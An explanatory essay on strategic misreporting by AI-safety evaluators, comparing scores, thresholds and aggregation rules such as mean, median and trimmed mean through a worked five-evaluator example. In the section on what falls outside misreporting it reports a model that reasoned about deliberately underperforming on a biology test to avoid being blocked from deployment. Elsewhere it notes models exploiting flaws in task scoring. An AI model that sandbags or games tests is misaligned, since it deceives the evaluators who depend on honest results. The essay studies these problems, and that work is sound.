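# How reporting formats and aggregation rules affect strategic misreporting of AI safety judgements

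## Who reports on a model's safety, and in what form

Before an AI company releases a new model, people test it and judge how dangerous it could be. They might check whether it would help someone make a weapon or break into a network, or whether it does things nobody asked it to do. Someone, usually the company's management, then uses their reports to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards. Many of the people who report have a stake in that decision. Strategic misreporting of a safety judgement means reporting something other than what one believes in order to change the decision or its consequences. For example, an evaluator who thinks a model deserves 7 out of 10 might report 3 to bring the average below the threshold for release.

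How much an evaluator can gain from a false report depends partly on the format, meaning the set of answers they may give, and partly on the aggregation rule, which combines several reports into one result. Voting theorists and researchers in mechanism design (the study of rules for people who act in their own interest) have worked on both for half a century. They know a good deal about which rules are strategyproof, meaning that the rules give nobody a reason to hide the result they prefer. Hardly any of that work concerns AI safety panels, and results about elections or sports judging apply to these panels only to the extent that the incentives are similar.

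### The people who report and what they stand to lose

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* pointed out that most of what the public knows about the risks of these models comes from the companies that build them. The developer employs the staff who run the tests, and some of them hold its shares. A bad verdict can delay a product their colleagues have spent a year on. When the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company was weeks from a stock market listing. METR compared Anthropic's August public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. The understatement was not necessarily strategic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported a similar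 gap between METR's estimate and a figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, and METR attributed that gap to having data on newer models.

Staff can also lose their jobs over whom they talk to. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for a "breach of trust". The company told The Wall Street Journal (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*) that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals. The three dispute this and say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes one of them, Jasmine Wang, as fearing that employees "will be too afraid to tell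 the auditors what's really going on". Whichever account is right, the remaining staff have a new reason to be careful with outsiders, whose reports depend heavily on talking to them.

Outside auditors depend on developers for access to models, and some also depend on them for money. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to unreleased models and free computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that this arrangement "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The companies also control the testing schedule. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

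Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that an auditor can also gain a stake in a favourable result through regular contracts from one company, shares kept from an earlier job there, or the hope of a future job there. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books and ignored signs of fraud. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that the fund choose and pay the assessors. Friendship can also make auditors more lenient. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors with a desk in a company's building go to staff drinks on a Friday and then find the company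 harder to criticise.

Some evaluators have policy aims that an alarming finding would help. Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed for legislation that would give "independent verification organizations" the job of checking AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics single out some evaluators, including people at METR, both for closeness to the companies and for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which fear of catastrophic AI risk is common. The same organisation can therefore be suspected of both understating and exaggerating risk. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the field's funding and found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that start evaluation groups, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluation groups. These ties establish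 motive and opportunity, but not that anyone distorted a finding. METR's report on Anthropic is one piece of evidence against distortion, because it was awkward for a company that was about to sell shares and whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

Members of expert panels usually have less money and more reputation at stake. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, convenes outside reviewers to grade AI companies. Such panellists may want to look rigorous to colleagues or want the grades to support a policy. Panellists with no ties to the industry are hard to find, because the people who know enough have generally worked in or near it. American cardiologists writing treatment guidelines handle such ties by letting a panellist connected to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

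Rival developers know the technology best and have the most obvious motive to rate a competitor's model harshly, since delaying its release gives them an opening in the market. They also have a reason to be lenient if the competitor will test their own model in return. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Both companies had already released the models, so the exercise reveals little about how rivals would behave if a launch depended on the results. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models, though some observers thought the idea was unlikely to survive competition between the laboratories.

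### Five formats

A score or grade places a model or a company on a scale. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades, and the AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots. Developers can still contribute to the evidence behind a grade. Before one round of grading, the institute sent companies a questionnaire, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's responses. Asked about outside testing before release, OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and several private testers.

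A ranking puts models in order without showing how far apart they are. Safety evaluators seldom produce a full one. The cross-tests of 2025 came close with a comparison, which is a ranking of only two models. According to VentureBeat's summary, the findings put OpenAI's o3 ahead of a Claude model on alignment, the extent to which a model does what its developers intend.

Threshold approval is a yes-or-no judgement that a model is on the safe side of a stated line. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards required at each level of capability, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, in effect answered no when she wrote, after reading METR's report, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed this threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her remark. Anthropic has also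 surveyed its staff about a capability threshold.

A probability lets evaluators state how sure they are, but published safety assessments rarely include a statement like "12% chance of serious harm". The closest example to hand is METR's estimate of how much faster AI development has become at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives it as 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval quantifies uncertainty about development speed rather than harm, and it is a statistical range, which differs slightly from a person's stated degree of belief.

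Outside evaluators mostly write free-text reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose. A text can include reasons and doubts that a grade leaves out, but more parties handle it before publication. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's November report, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder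 Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Numerical results seem firmer than prose, but they also leave room for discretion. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which measured the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete. The initial estimate was roughly 13 hours. It fell to about 6 after human reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. METR explained the adjustment openly, but an evaluator with a motive to misreport could choose whichever figure suited them and defend it plausibly. OpenAI's advice that evaluators state what claim a test supports and how they checked it is therefore relevant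 to misreporting as well as measurement.

An aggregation rule combines several reports into a single result. It may be a mean, a median (the middle report when all are in order), a majority vote or a requirement of unanimity. AI companies often have no definite rule. Managers read the reports and decide, and an outsider can't tell how much any one report counted. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. An unwritten rule also makes misreporting harder to study, because nobody can work out in advance what a false report would gain.

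### Outside evaluation in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Illinois SB 315 is the first state law on audits of AI developers, but it is unclear how far it binds anyone yet. NPR reported in the week of the accord that no law required third-party evaluation and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

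Much of the activity since then has been embedding, or placing outside evaluators inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September with Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to companies. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", except to things such as the design of its models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and reports that OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under the accord.

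The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company hasn't approved. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

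Apollo's terms, reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also shape what it can report. Apollo will judge four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and publish two written reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a finding that rests on what an employee said only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Without that permission, readers could not tell whether Apollo's silence on a topic meant that nothing was wrong or that OpenAI had refused to confirm a problem.

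The nearest thing to a common standard of independence is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. It has about 19 pages of minimum operating conditions and a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. SecureBio, which helped to write it, says it meets the conditions by taking no funding that depends on results, letting no developer control its work, disclosing other conflicts of interest, choosing its own methods and writing its own conclusions. Developers may point out confidential information for redaction but may not use redaction to hide poor results. The standard notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio had with Astra. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks for similar terms for evaluators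 inside the companies, as well as protection from retaliation and freedom to publish where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month or has an offer pending. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, covers the previous 48 months. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the checklist entry was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The standard bars the company under test, but not its competitors, from controlling an evaluator. Goodfire, now an assessor at OpenAI, took investment from Anthropic in 2025, and it is not public whether Anthropic has any control over it. His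 other complaints concern friends and relatives, donors' undisclosed stakes, and the use of future access to influence evaluators.

These are not equally serious. A look-back period would take one sentence to add, and Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to METR's own disclosures, so readers could learn of the talks despite the checklist. Future access is more serious, because disclosing the hope of an invitation next year does not remove that hope. People involved in the Forum's project had contacted Bak-Coleman after his earlier essay and pointed him to AEF-1, and his second essay responds to that. The Forum already concedes in its letter that its list is incomplete and that "far more work will be necessary".

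### Five evaluators and one model

In a hypothetical case for comparing formats and rules, five evaluators, A to E, privately judge a model's safety to be 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is safest. The company releases the model if the combined score is at least 6.5. If all five report what they believe, the mean is 35 ÷ 5 = 7 and the median is also 7, so the company releases the model under either rule. The mean is 0.5 points above the threshold, which corresponds to 2.5 points on the total of the five reports.

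The same beliefs can be reported in other formats. If the company asks only whether the model reaches 6.5, then C, D and E approve and A and B do not, so under simple majority rule the company releases it. A ranking would need at least one other model, and a probability would need a defined event, such as a serious incident within a year of release.

The five numbers show what each person believes about the model, but not what each person wants. E, whose number is 9, may have nothing to gain from it, or may be an auditor hoping for another contract. A may be a cautious academic, or may work for a competitor that wants a three-month delay.

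## What strategic misreporting is, and what it means to resist it

An evaluator misreports strategically when they give something other than their sincere report in order to change the group's result or its consequences, including consequences for their own income or standing. Their sincere report is the answer, among those the format allows, that states what they believe at the time. This definition doesn't depend on whether the belief is correct, so someone who believes a model deserves a 5 and reports 9 has misreported, even if the model later turns out to deserve a 9.

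### What falls outside the definition

An honest error is a sincere report of a false belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with a football referee who trusts the linesmen and always follows their calls. When a linesman is wrong, the referee is also wrong but still honest, because they say what they believe is most likely. An auditor who relies on a faulty test can make the same kind of error.

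Unconscious bias changes what an auditor believes. After three months among friendly engineers, an auditor may sincerely believe the right score is 8, when a stranger with the same evidence would believe it is 6. This can do as much damage as a deliberate false report, but better incentives for sincerity will not fix it, because the auditor's sincere report is already 8.

Evaluators can also mislead by publishing only some of their results, even if all of them are true. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies competing on benchmarks. To imitate how companies report in public, it makes each company's published score its highest measurement so far. Since the measurements are noisy, the best of ten will tend to overstate a model's ability even though all ten are genuine. Selection becomes misreporting when someone asks for an overall judgement and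 the evaluator gives one that, because of the results they left out, they don't believe. Fabrication is a clearer case. In an example from *Elicitability* (2025), a regulator asks a drug company to find out what fraction of the population its new drug works for. The company runs the trials itself and could falsify them undetected.

Finally, a model may sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on tests to hide what it can do. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, reproduce reasoning in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 noted that a high biology score would prevent its deployment, planned some wrong answers to stay under 50%, and then submitted the correct ones. They wrote at the time that the impulse to deceive testers had mostly come from people, as when Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected an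 emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Deception of this kind distorts the evidence itself, so sincere evaluators who watch the same rigged test will agree on the same wrong number, and no way of combining their reports will correct it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an evaluator believes the score should be 7 but reports 6 "to be safe". If the company asked for a cautious estimate, 6 may be the sincere answer. If it asked for a best estimate, 6 is a strategic misreport, even if well intended, because the evaluator lowered the number to make release less likely. If all five evaluators in the running example take off one point, their reports become 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The mean and the median both fall from 7 to 6, below the threshold of 6.5, and the company holds back a model that the panel as a whole considered good enough. If the threshold already included a margin for caution, the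 panel has now counted it twice. It is better to report 7 and argue openly for a higher threshold.

The other case is an auditor who drafts the finding that a model gives "serious help" with breaking into networks, talks to the developer, and then writes "some help". The new wording is sincere if the developer changed the auditor's mind, for example by pointing out that the test network had an unrealistic flaw. It is a strategic misreport if the auditor still thinks the help is serious but hopes to be invited back next year. A third possibility is that a pleasant conversation made the auditor see the finding more mildly without adding any evidence. This is bias, and the auditor may be unable to tell it from persuasion. A dated draft from before the meeting would show the change but not the reason for it, so the auditor should also have to write down what new fact justified it.

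### Three motives

Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, insist that a judge's message is not the same as the judge's preference. A wine judge can dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits. A judge may want to give the right grade, bring the final grade as close as possible to the right one, or manipulate the final grade for some unrelated reason. Judges may also want to grade like the other judges or differently from them. Three of these motives matter most for safety panels, because they call for different remedies.

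Some evaluators misreport to pull the group's result toward their own honest view. In the running example, A believes 5, and the sincere mean is 7. If A reports 0, the mean falls to 30 ÷ 5 = 6, which is closer to A's view and also below the threshold. The remedy is to change the aggregation rule. If the group uses the median instead, A gains nothing by reporting 0, because the middle report is still 7.

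Captured evaluators, such as an auditor who needs the next contract or a competitor who needs a delay, want a certain verdict whatever the evidence shows. Changing the rule can limit what they achieve without giving them a reason to say what they believe. Keeping them off the panel or removing their stake is more direct. Dave and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independent evaluation cover both recusal and pay that depends on results. Checking reports against other evidence can also help. *Elicitability* considers a principal who has some trusted data, perhaps too little to repeat the whole study, and makes the analyst's pay depend on how the report compares with that data.

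Other evaluators want to be seen as accurate or agreeable and may not care about the verdict. If A believes 5 but expects colleagues to say 7 or 8, A might report 7 to avoid looking alarmist. The median stays at 7 and the mean rises only to 7.4, but the company doesn't learn how worried its most worried evaluator is. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) warns that rewarding people for agreement can have this effect, since those who expect to be in the minority have a reason to suppress what they know. To counter this, the company can collect reports anonymously and before the evaluators talk to one another. If the truth eventually becomes known, it can also use a scoring rule to pay evaluators for accuracy.

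A remedy for misreporting from one motive can encourage misreporting from another. Anonymous reports protect a timid evaluator, but they also protect a captured one who doesn't want the 10 traced back to them. Choosing a remedy would be easier if motives were visible, but Balinski and Laraki describe judges' aims as completely unknown and liable to change from one competition to the next.

### Strategyproofness

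Strategyproofness is the strictest of the usual standards for resisting manipulation. Let f be the aggregation rule, t the result an evaluator likes best, s any other report they could make, r the reports of everyone else, and u(x) how much the evaluator likes result x. The rule is strategyproof if

u(f(t, r)) ≥ u(f(s, r))

for every evaluator, every preference under consideration, every s and every r. Because the inequality must hold for every r, evaluators need not guess what their colleagues will report, or whether those colleagues are honest.

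The phrase "every preference under consideration" limits the preferences for which a rule must be strategyproof. Botan's 2019 lecture, *Strategic Behavior in JA*, similarly defines a rule as strategyproof "for a class of preferences". Some limit is needed because, if people may have any preferences over three or more possible results, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that the only strategyproof rules that can produce every result are dictatorships. The usual limit for scores is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that an evaluator has one best result and, on either side of it, likes results less the further they are from it. The median of an odd number of reports is then strategyproof. Suppose A wants the result to be 5 and reports 5, but the median is 7. Any other report up to 7 would leave the median at 7, and a report above 7 would either leave it there or move it further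 from 5.

Another definition leaves preferences out. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, say that a person has an opportunity to manipulate when the group's result differs from their sincere judgement and a false report would move the result towards that judgement. The mean often gives such opportunities, but the median never does. Their earlier paper, *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), separates opportunities from incentives because opportunities depend only on the rule, whereas incentives also depend on what people want. A rule without opportunities removes the incentive to misreport for people who want the group to reach their own judgement, but it may not do so for people with other aims.

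### Weaker standards

Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that sincerity be each evaluator's best choice on average, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others are sincere. Suppose a company pays each evaluator $1,000 if their yes-or-no answer on whether a model has some hazard matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. An evaluator who found the hazard, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the colleague found it too, expects $700 for saying yes and $300 for saying no, so they do better by answering honestly. An evaluator who found it but puts that chance at 40% expects $400 for yes and $600 for no, so they do better by lying. The scheme therefore meets the requirement only if everyone who finds the hazard thinks the colleague probably found it too, and everyone who doesn't find it thinks the colleague probably didn't either. Even then, everyone always saying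 no is also an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own report. Each evaluator would collect $1,000, and the company would learn nothing about whether the model has the hazard.

Approximate strategyproofness allows a false report to bring some gain, as long as the gain is small. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, reviews results on large markets, where one participant's potential gain from acting strategically shrinks toward zero as the number of participants grows. These results give little assurance about a panel of five. Whether a gain is small also depends on how it is measured. Moving the average by a tenth of a point barely changes the score, but it can decide whether the company releases the model if the average is just below the threshold.

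A cap on influence limits how far one report can move the result, whatever the others report. With n evaluators on a scale from 0 to 10, one person can move the mean by at most 10 ÷ n, which is 2 points on a panel of five and 0.1 on a panel of a hundred. The median has no such general cap. If four evaluators report 0, 0, 10 and 10, the fifth can put the median anywhere on the scale. The mean therefore does better than the median on this standard, though it does worse on strategyproofness. In the running example, however, the median is steadier. The other reports are 6, 7, 8 and 9, so A can move the median only between 7 and 8 but can move the mean between 6 and 8. The cap also applies to all evaluators, including captured ones, because it doesn't depend on what they want.

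### From a strategyproof rule to honest beliefs

It is tempting to conclude that a panel with a strategyproof rule will report its honest beliefs. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The panel's rule is strategyproof.
2. So no evaluator can do better than to report the result they like best.
3. So each evaluator reports the result they like best.
4. The result an evaluator likes best is the score they believe the model deserves.
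5. So each evaluator reports what they believe.

For the median and single-peaked preferences, statement 1 is true, and statement 2 follows from the definition. The step to statement 3 is weaker, because an evaluator who cannot do better by misreporting may still do equally well. Under the median, A gets the same result by reporting 0 as by reporting 5, and might report 0 out of irritation. Novikov points out that a strategyproof rule such as the median can also have untruthful equilibria. If all five evaluators report 3, the median is 3, and no evaluator can change it alone, even though none of them believes the model is that bad. Still, an evaluator who understands the rule has no reason to prefer a false report, and statement 3 is a fair assumption for many panels.

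The assumption in 4 fails for a captured evaluator. Suppose A believes the right score is 5 but wants the company to release the model and would like the highest possible score, so A's best-liked result is 10. A reports 10, and the five reports become 10, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean and the median both rise from 7 to 8. With the threshold at 6.5, the company would have released the model anyway, but with a threshold of 7.5, A's report would have turned a hold into a release under either rule.

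The median is still strategyproof here. A's preferences are single-peaked, with the peak at 10, and A reported that peak truthfully. Strategyproofness gives people a reason to reveal the result they want, but the company learns what they believe only if they want the result to be accurate. Elections don't raise the problem in this form, because voters are supposed to say what they want. Since a safety panel's job is to say what is true, results about voting apply to it only with the extra assumption in 4.

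If a majority of the panel is sincere, the median still can't lie above the highest sincere report or below the lowest. The median of five reports can exceed every sincere report only if at least three reports do, and a panel with three sincere evaluators has only two others. If D and E are captured and report 10 while A, B and C sincerely report 5, 6 and 7, the median is 7. The mean is 38 ÷ 5 = 7.6, which is higher than any of the sincere reports.

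Staying within that range may offer little protection when the sincere evaluators disagree. If A and B are the captured ones, the reports are 10, 10, 7, 8 and 9, and the median is 9. A and B have raised the median by two points, to the top of the sincere range, and the mean by slightly less, to 8.8. With three captured evaluators the guarantee no longer holds, because they can set the median at 10 by themselves.

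The guarantee also doesn't make the result correct. Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes more likely to be exactly right as a panel grows. But they assume that members judge independently and are equally reliable, and that each has a better than even chance of not overestimating and a better than even chance of not underestimating. An evaluator who reports 10 for every model doesn't meet the condition on overestimating, because they overestimate every model that deserves less.

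### The revelation principle

The revelation principle limits how much a designer can gain by anticipating misreporting and using an indirect format instead of a plain question. Suppose a procedure has an equilibrium in which each person's report depends only on their own private information. Then there is another procedure that asks people for that information directly and has an equilibrium in which they answer honestly and the results are the same. The organiser builds it by working out from each person's answer what they would have reported strategically, then applying the old rule to those reports, so people no longer need to strategise themselves.

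The mean is an example of this, although it needs a separate proof because a person's best report under it depends on what the others want. Suppose again that all five evaluators want the result to match their own belief, and that they know one another's views. A and B report 0, while C, D and E report 10. The mean is 6, and no one can get a result they prefer by changing only their own report. B has the result B wants, A wants a lower one but cannot report less than 0, and the other three want a higher one but cannot report more than 10. Novikov gives a formula for an honest rule with the same outcome. For five people on this scale, the rule takes the median of their five preferred results and the fixed numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. In order, the nine numbers are 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9, so the median is 6.

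So a designer who wants to know what results are achievable can consider only procedures with honest answers. But a direct question won't necessarily get an honest answer. Under the mean, evaluators are asked directly for a score, and in this example all five exaggerate as far as the scale allows, including C, whose belief equals the sincere mean. The honest version isn't necessarily a good rule either. Here it produces the same result as the exaggeration, and the company holds back a model that it would have released on the sincere mean of 7. Novikov adds that the principle guarantees that a truthful equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one.

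The principle also gives little help in choosing between a score, a grade and a ranking. A direct procedure may require a lot of information, so a simpler format can be more practical. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* notes that when evaluators are already comparing a few alternatives, comparisons can be easier to specify and check than calibrated scores.

Captured evaluators are still a problem here, because the private information that people reveal includes what they want. If A again wants a 10, A can say so truthfully under the rule with the four fixed numbers. The middle number then rises from 6 to 7, and the company releases the model. Strategyproofness and the revelation principle also depend on the organiser announcing a rule and keeping to it. If a company has no such rule, evaluators can't rely on either for assurance that honesty is in their interest.

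## Scores and grades: mean, trimmed mean and median

Panels that report numbers usually average them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, point out that people average scores in paper reviews, student ratings of teachers and many engineering risk assessments, although theorists have long known that the mean gives participants a reason to exaggerate. They suggest that people have good reasons to use it anyway. If everyone is sincere, the mean gives better estimates by the usual squared-error measure. It also lets an outlying opinion count, and anyone can understand it.

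### Exaggeration under the mean

In the running example, where A to E believe 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and release takes a combined score of 6.5, A can block the release by reporting 0. More generally, an evaluator who wants the mean of n reports to equal t should report

n × t − (the sum of the other reports),

or the nearest score on the scale if that number falls outside it. A wants 5 and the other reports add up to 30, so the formula gives 25 − 30 = −5, and A reports 0. If everyone else were sincere, B would report 1, and D and E would both report 10.

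Suppose the company displays the scores and lets the evaluators revise them in turn. A reports 0, and the mean falls to 6. B wants a mean of 6 and changes nothing. C wants 7, which would require a score of 12, so C reports the maximum of 10. D and E also move to 10, and the mean rises to 7.2. B now has to report 0 to bring the mean back to 6, and does so. The reports are then 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, and nobody can gain by revising again. B and C had no reason to exaggerate until their colleagues did. According to Li and colleagues, revising in turn generally ends in an equilibrium like this, even if evaluators see only each other's latest reports and don't know what the others want.

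Their main theorem is that if all participants want different results, then in any equilibrium at most one of them reports a score strictly inside the scale. If someone does, the mean equals exactly what that person wants. In the running example, everyone reports an extreme. If B believed 6.5 instead of 6, B would report 2.5, the others would stay at the extremes, and the mean would be 6.5, just enough for release. B's 2.5 would look like a damning verdict even though B thinks the model exactly meets the threshold. The theorem assumes that participants know what the others want, though Li and colleagues find a similar pattern when participants know only the probabilities of what the others want.

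A company that receives scores of 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10 learns little more than which evaluators wanted a higher result and which wanted a lower one. It might also conclude that the evaluators are deeply divided, even though their beliefs differ by at most four points.

Real evaluators may not go this far, because they often have to give reasons, and a 0 for a fairly safe model is hard to defend. If each of the five can defend a score only within two points of their belief, the equilibrium reports are 3, 4, 8, 10 and 10. The mean is still the sincere mean of 7, because the exaggerations cancel out. They would not cancel if most of the people willing to exaggerate were on one side. If only A and B lowered their scores by two points, the mean would fall to 6.2 and the company would hold the model back.

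### Why the median is strategyproof

One way to compare the rules is to list the results that one evaluator can produce while the others' reports stay fixed. Under Novikov's general test, a rule is strategyproof exactly when this menu of results doesn't depend on the evaluator's own report and the rule always picks the result that is best for them according to that report. With the others at 6, 7, 8 and 9, A can produce any mean from 6 to 8. The mean fails the test because a report of 5 gives 7, although 6 is available and closer to 5. A can produce any median from 7 to 8, and a report of 5 gives 7, the closest result available.

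The proof holds for any odd number n of evaluators with single-peaked preferences. Let t be the result one evaluator likes best, and let m be the median when that evaluator reports t.

1. If m equals t, the evaluator already has their best result.
2. If m is above t, at least (n + 1) ÷ 2 of the reports are at m or higher. The evaluator's own report isn't one of them, because t is below m.
3. Those reports stay where they are whatever the evaluator does, so the median can't fall below m.
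4. Any other report therefore gives either m or a result further above t, and the evaluator likes neither better than m.
5. If m is below t, the same argument works in the other direction.

The proof does not hold when the number of evaluators is even and the median is calculated, as usual, by averaging the two middle reports. Suppose four evaluators believe 5, 6, 8 and 9, so the median is 7. The evaluator who believes 6 can report 4, which makes the middle reports 5 and 8 and moves the result to 6.5, closer to that evaluator's belief. To prevent this, a panel of four should agree in advance to use either the lower or the higher of the two middle reports.

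### Moulin's theorem and its phantom votes

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules. Suppose a rule uses only each person's favourite result, treats everyone alike, and never picks a result if another would be better for someone and worse for no one. On a scale with single-peaked preferences, such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers. Theorists call these numbers phantoms because they work like votes from people who aren't there. Without the third condition, there are n + 1 phantoms.

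A panel of five has four phantoms, so the rule takes the middle of nine numbers. Two phantoms at 0 and two at 10 cancel out, leaving the ordinary median. With all four at 0, the result is the lowest of the five reports. With three at 0 and one at 10, it is the second lowest, which is 6 in the running example, so the company holds the model back. All these rules are strategyproof for the same reason the ordinary median is, since no evaluator can move a phantom.

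A company can therefore build caution into the rule instead of relying on evaluators to shade their scores "to be safe". The choice of phantoms also determines which captured evaluators can do the most damage. Under the ordinary median, three evaluators who want release no matter what could set the result at 10. If the second-lowest report decides, they can't raise the result above the higher of the other two reports. But two rivals who want a delay can then set it at 0, which would take three under the ordinary median.

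Some strategyproof rules give people unequal weight. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, gives an example with four participants in which one person's report counts twice. A safety panel could likewise double-count the report of an auditor with no financial ties to the developer. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that a median formula also covers unequal rules if the phantom values can depend on which people are involved, not just how many.

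Moulin's theorem also helps explain what strategic evaluators do to the mean. As the previous section noted, when they exaggerate, the outcome is the median of their true preferred results and phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8. These are the panel's means when four, three, two or one of its members report 0 and the rest report 10. Novikov's formula shows that an evaluator whose preferred result falls between two neighbouring phantoms can decide the outcome alone, as B does when B believes the score should be 6.5.

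So a company that averages the scores of strategic evaluators is in effect using a median with phantoms that it didn't choose and that depend on the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, the phantoms would be at 2.8, 4.6, 6.4 and 8.2, and the same five people would produce a mean of 6.4 instead of 6. If they scored sincerely, their beliefs of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 would give a mean of 7 on either scale.

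### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean leaves out some of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Li and colleagues call it a common patch when much depends on the result, as in figure skating. With five evaluators, dropping one report from each end leaves three to average, and dropping two from each end leaves the median.

The sincere trimmed mean in the running example is (6 + 7 + 8) ÷ 3 = 7. A gains nothing by reporting 0, because the rule already leaves A's report out. But if B alone reports 0, the rule drops that 0 and E's 9, and the result is (5 + 7 + 8) ÷ 3 = 6.67, closer to the 6 that B wants. Trimming removes the incentive to exaggerate for the most extreme evaluators but not for more moderate ones. If A and B both report 0, the rule drops only one of the zeros and the result falls to 5.

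| Result in the running example | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Only A reports 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| A and B both report 0 | 4.8 | 5 | 7 |
| Everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them | 6 | 6.67 | 7 |
| The most one person can move the result on any panel of five | 2 | 3.33 | 10 |

The fourth row shows one equilibrium for each rule, though the trimmed mean and the median have others. The order of the rules reverses in the last row, where the median is the riskiest of the three when a panel is sharply divided and a captured evaluator is in the middle.

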